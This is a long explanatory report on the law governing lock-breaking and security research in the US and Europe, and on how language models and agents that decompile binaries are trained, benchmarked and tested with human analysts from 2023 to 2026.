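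To qualify, researchers had to acquire the device lawfully and work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm. They had to use what they learned primarily to improve security or safety, without helping anyone infringe copyright. They also could not violate "any applicable law".

The U.S. Copyright Office (2018) removed the list of devices and the word "controlled" from its research exemption. Researchers could now study software on any device they had lawfully acquired, including industrial equipment, or on someone else's system if its owner or operator agreed. They still had to avoid harm, but their tests no longer had to resemble laboratory experiments.

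The exemption still required researchers to obey every other law, which worried them because anyone who broke an unrelated rule would lose the exemption and become liable under section 1201 as well. TLPC's *Security Research Exemption Modification Petition* (2020), from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that researchers needed difficult legal analysis for each new project and that this deterred a great deal of work. The clinic also made a free speech argument, citing a judge's finding in Green v. Department of Justice that the DMCA burdens the use and sharing of computer code. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected the broad constitutional challenge in that case.

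The researchers won this point in the rulemaking. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2021 rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, replaced the requirement with a warning that the exemption gives no protection from other laws, so breaking another law no longer automatically cancels the exemption. The Office kept the condition that a researcher must break the lock "solely" for good-faith security research, and it renewed the exemption unchanged in 2024.

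An American who bought a home-security hub like the one that Adepts of 0xCC took apart could therefore break a lock on its firmware to look for flaws. The exemption's wording does not distinguish between researchers who read the code unaided and those who use a language model. The exemption would not cover someone who extracted the firmware to sell a cheaper copy of the hub.

### Preserved software may leave the building, but games may not

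The statute's permanent exception for libraries lets them break a lock only to decide whether to buy a copy. This makes it almost useless for preservation, so archivists have had to rely on the rulemaking.

A 2015 exemption covers games that need to contact a server before they will start. Once the publisher has shut the server down, owners may alter their copies to play at home. Libraries, archives and museums may do the same to preserve the game, but may not make it available outside their premises. They may also break locks on a console's own software where preservation requires it, but individual players may not.

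The 2018 rule extended the exemption to other software that is no longer reasonably available to buy, such as an old word processor that an archive needs to open an author's files. It also covered games that never needed a server, and let institutions preserve an online game if they lawfully held both the player's program and the server's. Few institutions have a publisher's server code, so few could use this last permission.

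In 2021 the Office allowed institutions to offer preserved software remotely, though still not games. They could give access to only one user at a time, for a limited period, and only if they had no notice that the user wanted the software for anything other than private study, scholarship or research.

The Software Preservation Network, a group of libraries and archives, sought a broader exemption in 2024. For ordinary programs, the Copyright Office agreed to let an institution admit as many simultaneous users as it has lawfully owned copies. This helps an archive with ten copies of an operating system, but an archive with one copy can still admit only one user at a time. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, which drafted comments for the network, had objected that researchers' access would then depend on how many copies institutions acquired before distribution stopped.

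The Office refused the larger request, which was for remote access to games. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents game publishers, argued that remote collections could become a free "online arcade" and damage the market for re-released classics. The Register agreed, according to infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024). At a hearing that April, the association's lawyer, Steve Englund, said he knew of no set of limits under which its members would support remote access.

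The archivists had spent three years on the request. The Video Game History Foundation's *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024) stressed that the request concerned out-of-print games in library collections. Phil Salvador's 2023 survey for the foundation found that only 13 percent of games released in the United States before 2010 were still on sale. The publishers' concern about re-releases therefore applied to a small part of the historical record, although nobody can be sure which old games publishers will re-release. The Office could have excluded games still on sale from the exemption, but people may also play out-of-print games for fun, and the Register was not satisfied that the proposed safeguards would limit access to research uses.

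These exemptions do little to help the volunteers behind many game reconstructions, because a few enthusiasts who coordinate online will rarely qualify as an archive. To qualify, an organisation needs a public-service mission, professional services, lawfully acquired collections and reasonable digital security. Volunteers may not need an exemption if their copy of the game has no access lock, but they still need a defence for the copying.

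### The failed request for AI research

The 2024 cycle also included a request to break locks on generative AI systems to study them. The request was first aimed at testing for bias, but supporters widened it to research on trustworthiness generally, including whether systems produce sexually explicit or infringing output. The film industry's Motion Picture Association and the App Association, a group of software developers, were among the opponents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024) reported that opponents warned of piracy, more cyberattacks and weaker incentives to innovate.

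NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. She accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. A company can close a researcher's account or forbid testing in its terms of service. Neither is a lock on a copyrighted work, so an exemption from section 1201 would not help.

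The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed part of this reasoning, the Office's confirmation that common techniques for testing AI systems do not violate section 1201. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms. The refusal concerned research on AI systems and did not affect people who use AI to study other software.

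### Permission to break a lock, but not to supply the tool

The rulemaking covers only the act of breaking an access lock. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, distinguishes that act from supplying tools for it, and the Librarian of Congress cannot grant exemptions from the ban on tools. Under the statute, nobody may use a triennial exemption as a defence to a claim under that ban.

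In practice, the exemption mostly helps people who can already unlock programs themselves. If a small museum has a locked program that it may lawfully preserve but no staff who can unlock it, a company that sold the museum an unlocking tool could be liable, and so could a consultant who unlocked the program for it. The ban also covers the "manufacture" of tools, which leaves some doubt about whether researchers may write them for their own use.

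The permanent exceptions allow some sharing of tools. Section 1201(f) lets a developer build a tool for interoperability and share it solely for that purpose. Encryption researchers may give tools to their collaborators, and security testers may distribute tools made solely for authorised testing. A researcher who qualifies only under a triennial exemption has no such permission.

### The rulemaking due to finish in 2027

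According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions in the next cycle, and on 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing all but one exemption. The exemptions for security research and preservation are therefore likely to continue on their present terms until October 2030.

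The Copyright Office renewed every repair exemption except the one for medical devices. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Philips, the industry group AdvaMed, and entertainment trade groups opposed renewing it. AdvaMed argued that a device's diagnostic software and manuals are separate works from the software that treats patients, and that manufacturers lock and sell them separately. The Office decided that this new evidence might make its earlier record unreliable, so the repairers must make their case again.

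Petitioners also filed 25 requests for new or broader exemptions. The Office grouped these, with medical device repair, into ten classes. Gayed mentions two classes on video games, a broad one on repair, and one on removing software that tracks what people watch on smart televisions, but none on AI or decompilation. Supporters must file their first comments by 7 December 2026 and opponents must file theirs by 22 February 2027. Supporters may then reply by 22 March.

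Two of the petitions to renew the security research exemption concern the threat of lawsuits and do not mention AI or decompilation either. In a *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who helped win the original exemption, state that copyright holders have continued to threaten one of them over research on voting machines. They also know of software makers that threatened journalists who reported on such research. Specter's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) cites a new study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas in which researchers still named the DMCA as a legal risk. Petitioners have an obvious reason to stress the threats, but both documents are sworn statements, and the Office accepted the case for renewal.

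AI did come up in a dispute about a different exemption, which lets university researchers break locks on books and films for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. Responding to publishers, the Office confirmed that the exemption covers assembling data to train an AI model. But the exemption for texts expressly excludes computer programs, so a university could not use it to unlock commercial software and train a decompiler on the result.

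Congress may also change who decides on exemptions. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and move powers to the Register. Mullin (2026) opposed the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has often supported petitioners. The Librarian already tends to follow the Register's advice on exemptions, so the bill might have little effect on what the exemptions contain.

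### When research reaches someone else's computer

Researchers who test the maker's server as well as their own device also have to consider intrusion law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. For decades prosecutors and companies argued that someone who broke a website's terms, or used permitted access for a forbidden purpose, exceeded their authorisation.

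The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for about $5,000 as part of an FBI sting. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorised access only if they obtain information from files, folders or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren had not done so, despite his corrupt motive, because he was entitled to use the database for police work.

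This removed much of the risk for a researcher who uses an ordinary account in a way the provider dislikes. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can make part of a system off limits, or whether a contract can too.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the one in the section 1201 exemption but adds online services. Searching for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. The department could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

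European countries have their own intrusion laws, and a German case shows how closely decompilation and intrusion can be connected. In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a fault in a client's software, made by Modern Solution. The programmer found a readable database password inside the program, then took the separate step of using it to enter the company's database, and discovered that the database exposed the data of about 700,000 shoppers. After the flaw became public, the company complained to the police, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000.

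A 2022 EU directive on network security encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution, but leaves the details to them. Since February 2023, Belgian law has protected people who test a system without permission, provided that they do not intend to harm or defraud and go no further than necessary. They must notify the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, send a full report within 72 hours, and get the centre's consent before publishing. Portugal adopted a similar protection in December 2025. It excludes methods such as phishing and requires researchers to delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

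Germany's justice ministry proposed in November 2024 to exempt people who enter a system to find and report a flaw, but the governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament could act. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence even if the person only wanted to report a flaw. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws within set safeguards.

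## Language models trained to decompile, and how their output is judged, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models to turn disassembly into C. On the best-known test, a small model from 2024 correctly reconstructed about 45 percent of functions, and a larger one from 2026 reached almost 99 percent. Scores are much lower on stricter tests, which also show that a model can make code tidier but less accurate.

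### Two designs

An end-to-end model translates disassembly into C. For the arena test, it would generate the whole function from three instructions, including the comparison with 49. A refinement model rewrites a conventional decompiler's output as cleaner C. Its input could be Ghidra's version of the arena test, which contains names such as `FUN_00101139` and `param_1`.

Refinement makes the model's task easier because the decompiler has already traced the loops and conditions, and its output looks much the same whichever processor runs the binary. But the model also starts with the decompiler's mistakes. When Kohli and colleagues ran eight published systems on the same functions, the five given decompiler output reproduced the original behaviour 36 percent of the time on average, while the three given disassembly did so between 3 and 7 percent of the time.

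To train either kind of model, researchers compile open-source functions and store each one beside the machine code it produced. The model receives the disassembly or the decompiler's output, x, and learns to predict the original source one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

```
loss = -log P(y1 | x) - log P(y2 | x, y1) - ... - log P(yn | x, y1 ... yn-1)
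```

Here y1 to yn are the tokens of the original source code, and P is the probability the model gave to each. The loss is low when the model would have written nearly the same text as the programmer. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* points out that this rewards resemblance to the source and does not measure how the code behaves. Writing `<` where the programmer wrote `<=` can change what the program does, but it may change only one token among hundreds.

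### What counts as a good decompilation

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 papers. Most of them ask one of these questions:

- How similar is the text? Edit similarity, for example, depends on how many characters someone would have to change to turn the output into the original source. It penalises harmless changes of name and barely registers a wrong operator.
- Does the code compile? A stricter version also requires the function to accept the same inputs, in the same order, as the code that calls it expects.
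- Does it behave correctly? Re-executability is the share of functions that compile and give the right outputs on a set of tests.
- Is it readable? Researchers use formulas, such as an index that combines 31 features of the code, or ask another language model to compare two outputs.
- Does it compile back to the original bytes? This is the standard for matching decompilation, and the hardest to meet.

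A function can do well on most of these and still be wrong. Suppose a shop packs ten items to a box and charges $4 a box:

```c
int shipping_cost(int items)
{
    int boxes = (items + 9) / 10;
    return boxes * 4;
}
```

Whole-number division in C discards the remainder, so adding 9 first rounds the number of boxes up. A model might reconstruct the function like this:

```c
int shipping_cost(int item_count)
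{
    int boxes = item_count / 10 + 1;
    return boxes * 4;
}
```

This output compiles, resembles the original and is arguably easier to read. It would pass tests with 1, 5, 12 and 27 items, but it charges $8 instead of $4 for ten items and makes the same mistake at all other multiples of ten. Re-executability is therefore only as reliable as the choice of test inputs.

### Rising scores on short problems

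LLM4Decompile, released in 2024, was an early open series of models in both designs. Its developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model for writing code, on pairs of source code and binaries. They also translated the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark into C, creating the test that most later work uses. Researchers usually compile each problem at four optimisation levels, from O0 (almost none) to O3 (the heaviest), and average the results.

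*CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) built on LLM4Decompile's smallest refinement model, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Zhang and Li had a larger model summarise the purpose of each training function, and trained the small model to use the summaries. For each function it decompiles, CoDe-R writes one version using a predicted summary and one without, compiles both, and keeps the one whose instructions are closer to the original's. CoDe-R raised re-executability from 44.8 to 50.0 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for Ghidra's unedited output.

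SK2Decompile, a 2026 system, uses one model to recover the structure of the code and another to choose names. Its developers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The structure model was rewarded for code that compiled and used the right placeholders, and the naming model for names close to the originals. Neither reward depended on what the code did when it ran.

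*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for how its decompiled code behaved. After ordinary training on pairs, the model trained on 10,000 further functions that came with tests. The main reward was −1 for code that did not compile, −0.6 for a crash or timeout, −0.3 for wrong outputs and +1 for passing every test. Smaller rewards encouraged valid C and a structure like the original's, and a penalty discouraged revisions that made a good attempt worse.

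AutoDecompiler also gets up to three rounds of feedback when it is in use. In one example, a function should have returned 3, 5 and 7, but the first attempt returned 3, 7 and 9. The system added the failed test to the model's instructions, and the second attempt corrected the formula.

The table gives average re-executability on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of short problems. The first two rows come from Zhang and Li. The rest come from Liu, Sun and colleagues, who took SK2Decompile's scores from its own paper.

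| Model | Parameters | Input | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 1.3 billion | Decompiler output | 44.8% | – |
| CoDe-R | 1.3 billion | Decompiler output | 50.0% | – |
| SK2Decompile | 6.7 billion | Decompiler output | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| AutoDecompiler | 6.7 billion | Disassembly | 79.3% | 66.4% |
| AutoDecompiler | 6.7 billion | Decompiler output | 94.1% | 64.8% |
| AutoDecompiler | 30 billion | Disassembly | 88.1% | 69.5% |
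| AutoDecompiler | 30 billion | Decompiler output | 98.7% | 68.3% |

AutoDecompiler's lead on HumanEval warrants some caution. The model receives failed tests and their expected outputs while it revises, so comparing it with a model that gets one attempt is fair only if the final score uses different tests. An analyst with only a binary would also have to create such tests first, by running the binary. The scores may not cover the same problems either. The largest model scored 98.11 percent at O1, which does not match any whole number of successes out of 164 problems, although the scores for DeepSeek-V4, a general-purpose model in the same comparison, do match whole numbers.

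The gains are also smaller when test conditions differ from those in training. For the middle-sized model, reinforcement learning added 21 percentage points on HumanEval but fewer than 3 on MBPP. The model's training data came from one compiler, GCC, and one decompiler, the commercial tool IDA Pro. Its HumanEval score fell from 94 to 65 percent when Liu, Sun and colleagues switched the compiler to Clang, and to 51 percent when they instead switched the decompiler to Ghidra.

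### Code that passes its tests and still differs

In September 2026, *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* tested eight systems using fuzzing rather than hand-picked inputs. Fuzzing software automatically generates many inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The method runs the original and decompiled functions on the same inputs, then compares their return values and their changes to memory.

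One function in the study, `decode6`, converts a position in a list into coordinates on a grid. The grid is divided into bands six columns wide, except for a narrower last band. The function came with ten tests, none of which reached the last band. SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile both passed all ten, but on 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile matched the original on only 70 and LLM4Decompile on only 66. SK2Decompile merged the fixed number 6 with the variable width of the band. LLM4Decompile replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows when the numbers are large. The unedited output of Ghidra and of Hex-Rays, IDA Pro's decompiler, matched on all 100.

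Across three standard test sets, 4.9 percent of the outputs that passed every supplied test behaved differently on the generated inputs. Correcting for this would lower most published scores modestly, though the share was 13 percent for one system on HumanEval.

The problem was worse on 291 functions from real libraries on GitHub. Ghidra's output compiled for 75 percent of them and matched the original's behaviour for 74 percent. After LLM4Decompile rewrote it, 90 percent compiled but only 62 percent matched, so judging by recompilation alone would have favoured the less accurate output. The rewrite fixed 42 functions that Ghidra had got wrong but broke 77 that Ghidra had got right.

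The likely cause is that a model producing clean C has to make up the missing field or type where a decompiler would leave a placeholder. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53 percent of outputs with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20 percent of the others. The gap could arise because models invent more when functions are harder, but it remained among functions of similar length.

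Systems that edited more cautiously lost less accuracy. DeGPT, a refinement system that the researchers ran with a newer model, removed only 16 percent of the decompiler's placeholders and matched the original on 69 percent of the GitHub functions. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, matched on 71 percent when it rewrote output from Hex-Rays, compared with 78 percent for the Hex-Rays output alone. Both systems made the code easier to read but lost some accuracy.

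AutoDecompiler scored 1 percent on HumanEval in the September study, but its end-to-end versions scored 73 to 88 percent in AutoDecompiler's own paper. Ghidra scored 81 percent in the September study and 14 percent in the AutoDecompiler paper. Part of Ghidra's gap may be because its output often compiles only if someone defines its placeholder types. AutoDecompiler's gap has no clear explanation. Neither paper's scores are a safe basis for ranking the two tools until someone reproduces one set or the other.

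### What larger tests add

In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had already found that more readable decompiled code can be less accurate. They took 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs, put each decompiled function back into its program, ran the program on the same inputs as before, and checked whether every branch went the same way the same number of times. Hex-Rays' output passed for 42 percent of functions. When GPT-4o was asked to improve that output, its versions passed for 35 percent. Code from MLM, a specialised model, passed for 20 percent, although the language model that judged readability rated MLM's code far above Hex-Rays'.

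These models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to the paper's summary, models had "52.2% lower functionality correctness" than commercial tools. That figure is the relative difference between MLM and Hex-Rays. The difference between GPT-4o and Hex-Rays was 17 percent.

The October 2026 review by Kohli and colleagues is more current and covers more kinds of binary. They compiled 500 functions for nine types of processor at five optimisation settings, with and without names, producing 45,000 samples. Agent4Decompile, which repairs its output in response to compiler errors and failed tests, had the highest re-executability, at 58 percent, but only 22 percent of its functions compiled back to the original bytes. SK2Decompile scored 33 percent, less than half its published HumanEval score, though the reviewers gave it output from Ghidra and its developers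 had trained it on output from IDA Pro.

The code Agent4Decompile produced was hardly more readable than Ghidra's. A separate experiment suggests that compiler feedback is the reason. One round of feedback raised the re-executability of a general-purpose model's output by about a quarter, but the model added defensive code to satisfy the compiler, which made the output harder to read.

Most of this research concerns C. Kohli and colleagues tested a general-purpose model with compiler feedback on versions of the same 50 functions in several languages. It recovered 59 percent of the functions in C, 12 percent in C++ and 1 percent in Rust. When it translated the C++ and Rust binaries into C instead, it recovered 27 and 10 percent. Much commercial software is written in C++, so scores on C functions probably overstate how well these models could decompile it.

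Tests can also put a decompiler at an unfair disadvantage. In *ExeBench-FHD*, Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) found nine faults in ExeBench, a collection of 6.56 million C functions that many researchers use for training and testing. Three of these faults are omissions of information that a real binary would contain.

One of the missing pieces is the value of constants that a compiler stores outside the function's instructions. In one example, a function subtracted 1.5 from a number, but the input showed only the address where the 1.5 was stored. The model guessed 1.0 and failed. Another is the order of a function's inputs. On ordinary PCs, whole numbers and decimals are passed in separate sets of storage slots, so a function that takes a whole number and then a decimal can compile to the same instructions as one that takes them in the opposite order. The calling code would show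 the order, but ExeBench leaves it out. The third is an input that the function never uses, which can vanish during optimisation even though the test still supplies it.

Ashok and colleagues gave GPT 6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, one attempt at each function in the test set, with the functions compiled for PCs at optimization level O2. It passed 80.5 percent from disassembly alone and 84.1 percent when also given the missing information. For functions that read stored constants, the pass rate rose from 56 to 76 percent. The 500 functions in the October review come from the same test set, so missing information may also have caused some of the failures there. Other faults raise scores. Over a quarter of the functions in the test set have trivial bodies of a line or two, so a decompiler has very little to get wrong.

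GPT 6 Sol's result also weakens the case for specialised models, because GPT 6 Sol had no special training for this test. Liu, Sun and colleagues found something similar on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-V4 scored 72 percent by itself and 94 percent as an agent, which matched their own middle-sized model. Small specialised models still have practical advantages, because they are cheap and a company can run them without sending a confidential binary to anyone else.

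### From single functions to whole programs

The best current systems can usually reconstruct a short C function well enough to pass its tests, especially with feedback. But programs contain thousands of functions, and small error rates add up. If a model gets 95 percent of functions right and its errors are independent, a program of 100 functions has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of containing no errors. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance is 37 percent for 100 functions and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and many would be in code that rarely runs.

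Decompiled functions also have to work together. Two functions that use the same player record must use the same location for the level, but a model that sees one function at a time may give the record a different layout each time. In the review's experiment with other languages, 80 to 88 percent of the C++ and Rust functions compiled but could not run in the test because they were written to accept the wrong inputs. Testing a single function also leaves out tasks such as finding where the function begins and supplying the definitions it depends on. Agents that can search a whole binary and run tools on it are better suited to these tasks, and they need different tests.

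Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, came closer to testing whole programs. They wrote 240 small functions in eight source files and compiled the files in many ways into 640 binaries. Five conventional decompilers processed each binary. Language models then had up to 50 rounds to repair the decompiled code into a working program, and the researchers compared what the original and rebuilt programs printed.

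The best pairing of decompiler and repair model achieved an exact or partial match in 22.3 percent of cases, and an exact match in only 1.2 percent. Changing the decompiler altered the results by a factor of up to 20, while changing the repair model altered them by a factor of 1.6. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that decompilers lose some information that no repair model can recover.

This is weak evidence about the specialised models, which were not used in the rebuilding. The programs were also deliberately full of difficult features. But the result shows that successful compilation guarantees little. Even the best pairing's rate of exact or partial matches was about 50 percentage points below the rate at which programs compiled.

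### Ports, security audits and court cases

How much these errors matter depends on what someone does with the code. A team porting an old game needs code that compiles, and can run the original beside the new version to look for differences. If the arena opens at the wrong level, a player will probably notice, and the team can fix it. The team may even want some differences, such as a higher resolution. Errors in rare situations can survive for years, but they are ordinary bugs, and a team can rule out most of them by requiring the new code to compile to the same bytes as the original.

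Security auditors look for those rare situations. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* also tested 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, each of which crashed on a particular input. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, and 25 of those no longer crashed. No crashes disappeared in Ghidra's output. A model can remove a flaw by adding a check or changing the size of a type, which makes the code look safer than the program people are running. An auditor who tested only the reconstruction would wrongly clear the original. It is safer to use the model's version to decide where to look, and then confirm every finding, including the absence of a flaw, on the binary.

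Decompiled code could mislead a court even if it behaves exactly like the original program. An expert in a copyright case may want to show that one program copied another's expression, but the names and layout in a model's output come partly from the model. If the model was trained on the claimant's source code, a resemblance to that code might come from the training and would then not be evidence that the defendant copied it.

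Tidying decompiled code can also remove evidence of copying. Part of the case against Atari was that its Rabbit program contained equivalents of Nintendo instructions that Rabbit did not need. A refinement model might well delete such instructions as clutter. An expert would therefore do better to rely on the binary and its disassembly, and to use the model's output only to explain them.

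## From assistants to agents: tests with human analysts and on unseen programs, 2025 to 2026

Analysing a whole program takes more than translating its functions one by one. A language model can work as an assistant, answering questions about the function a person is reading, or as an agent, running tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding the next step itself. In an experiment with models from around 2024, an assistant made novices faster but did little for experts. By autumn 2026, the best agents could complete, without human help, most tasks in a test on programs of about 17,000 lines.

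### An experiment with 48 analysts

*Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented in February 2026, began with a survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two-thirds found the models occasionally helpful, a quarter found them highly helpful, and 7 percent found them no help. Respondents most often asked a model to summarise a function.

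Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half called themselves novices and averaged two years' experience, and half called themselves experts and averaged six. Each analysed two programs of about 450 lines, a server and an encrypted file manager, with a model's help on one that the researchers picked at random. Each program protected a secret file, and participants had to explain in writing how someone could read it. They worked in the decompiler IDA Pro, where they could ask the model to summarise a function, rename its variables or look for flaws. They could not run either program.

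The researchers recorded more than 109 hours of work. They scored each explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken, so someone who scored 4 in 50 minutes had an understanding rate of 0.08.

Novices' average rate was 98 percent higher with a model than without one, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. An experiment with 24 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference, so this doesn't prove that the novices matched the experts. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.04 in one passage and 0.06 in an earlier one. Their rate with a model was 0.07, so the gain would be much smaller if the earlier figure is right.

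The experts' rate barely changed. With a model, they got through some standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast, but on two functions with custom logic, experts who had a model took more than three times as long as those who didn't. The models gave suitable names to 85 percent of functions containing a known algorithm, compared with 66 percent for people. For the other functions, the figures were 57 percent for the models and 65 percent for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

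Participants who had a model added more names, comments and types to the code. Experts went from 54 additions to 84, and novices from 41 to 67. Only the additions people made themselves correlated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a theory of what the function does, and that accepting a model's name skips this step. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may name more of it.

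The clearest harm came from flaws that models invented. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) after a model suggested it, and each spent more than twice the average time on the function concerned. People who used the flaw-finding feature more also tended to score lower, although people who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it. Models did not make mistakes more common overall. Ten explanations written with a model contained an error, as did ten written without one.

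Nine of the ten best performers with a model were among the eleven people who asked it all their questions the first time they opened a function. Each of the two findings rests on very few people, but together they are consistent with the model giving a useful first impression and little help after that.

The experiment is better evidence about people than about current models, because participants chose from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period. Both programs were small and unobfuscated. The ban on running them probably mattered most, because running a program is one of the best ways to rule out a suggested flaw.

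### How an agent works through a binary

An agent can run the program and choose what to read. All the agents that *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) examined decompile their target, but the decompiler's output is only a starting point. Software that connects agents to decompilers is easy to get. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that links coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the disassemblers Ghidra, IDA and Hopper. The project has more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

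In *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), a controlling program sends the model its task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with one command, and the controlling program runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or time runs out.

Suppose someone asks an agent when the arena opens in the game from the earlier examples. It might proceed like this:

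1. **Query the decompiler.** The agent searches the program's text for "arena", finds the message "Reach level 50 to enter the arena", and decompiles the function that displays it.
2. **Follow the calls.** That function displays the message whenever `FUN_00101139` returns a no. The agent decompiles `FUN_00101139` as well and finds `0x31 < param_1`.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** The input is probably the player's level, so the arena should open at level 50.
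4. **Rename.** The agent changes the function's name to `meets_arena_level` and the input's name to `player_level`.
5. **Run the program.** It starts the game with a level 50 character, and the arena stays closed.
6. **Revise.** The agent returns to the calling code and sees that the game subtracts one level for each curse on the character. The test character had one curse. The agent changes `player_level` to `effective_level` and tests again with the curse removed.

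A model that only translated the seven bytes of the arena test would have stopped after the second step and given a wrong answer, even though it had translated the function correctly. For this reason, David and Gervais tell every model in their test to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis.

In a program with thousands of functions, the loop may run for hundreds of steps, but a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. The CrackMeBench controller shortens long outputs and drops the oldest exchanges when the conversation no longer fits. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) lists loss of focus over repeated rounds as a common failure that gets worse when an agent has to stay consistent across many functions.

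The agent can use the analysis database as external memory, so it needn't work out the same function twice. Ghidra and IDA save names, types and comments in a project file and display them wherever they apply. If the agent renames `FUN_00101139` at step 4, the new name appears in every function that calls it, and is still there 300 steps later, when the reasoning behind it is no longer in the model's context.

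The database also preserves mistakes. If the agent had skipped the test in step 5, it would have kept treating `player_level` as established in every function it opened later. This is a reason to take the human study's finding about machine-made names seriously, even though the models in it are old.

### Puzzles of a few dozen lines

Researchers have mostly tested agents on puzzles. *Reveree* (2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver extracts a hidden string from a program, as the standard substitute for real reverse engineering. The main part of CrackMeBench, a recent example, has 12 purpose-written programs of 17 to 54 lines that each check a password, a serial number or a file. The agent has five minutes to find an input that the program accepts.

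GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, solved five. Of eight puzzles that hobbyists had published online, they solved three, two and one respectively. Some failures had little to do with understanding, because agents found the code that checked the input but kept exploring and ran out of time before submitting an answer.

Other tests isolate a particular skill. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests how well models recover clear code from obfuscated decompiler output, but most of its nine models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are several generations old. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent must write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one. The agent can run the original and read its manual but cannot read its code, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. All 200 targets are open-source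 projects, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, so a model may have seen the original source in training.

Tests on tiny or famous programs show little about how an agent would handle an unfamiliar commercial product. GPT-5.5 solved 92 percent of CrackMeBench's main puzzles in five minutes each, but it fully solved fewer than 4 percent of the binaries in a larger test that allowed six hours.

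### SRE-Bench's private programs

That test is SRE-Bench. It first appeared in August 2026 as ReverseEngBench, on the website of the testing company Vals AI, and its developers have since revised it and added newer models. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, report that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch. The programs average 16,900 lines, are written in C, C++, Rust or Go, and have never been public. They fall into five types:

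| Program | Number | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Network client | 4 | Write a client that gets through every stage of an encrypted protocol with a live server |
| Dungeon game | 4 | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| File compressor | 4 | Write the missing decompressor and recover six archives exactly |
| Simulated malware | 4 | Write a tool that undoes its effects without damaging the user's own data |
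| Device firmware | 3 | Take progressively fuller control of an emulated chip |

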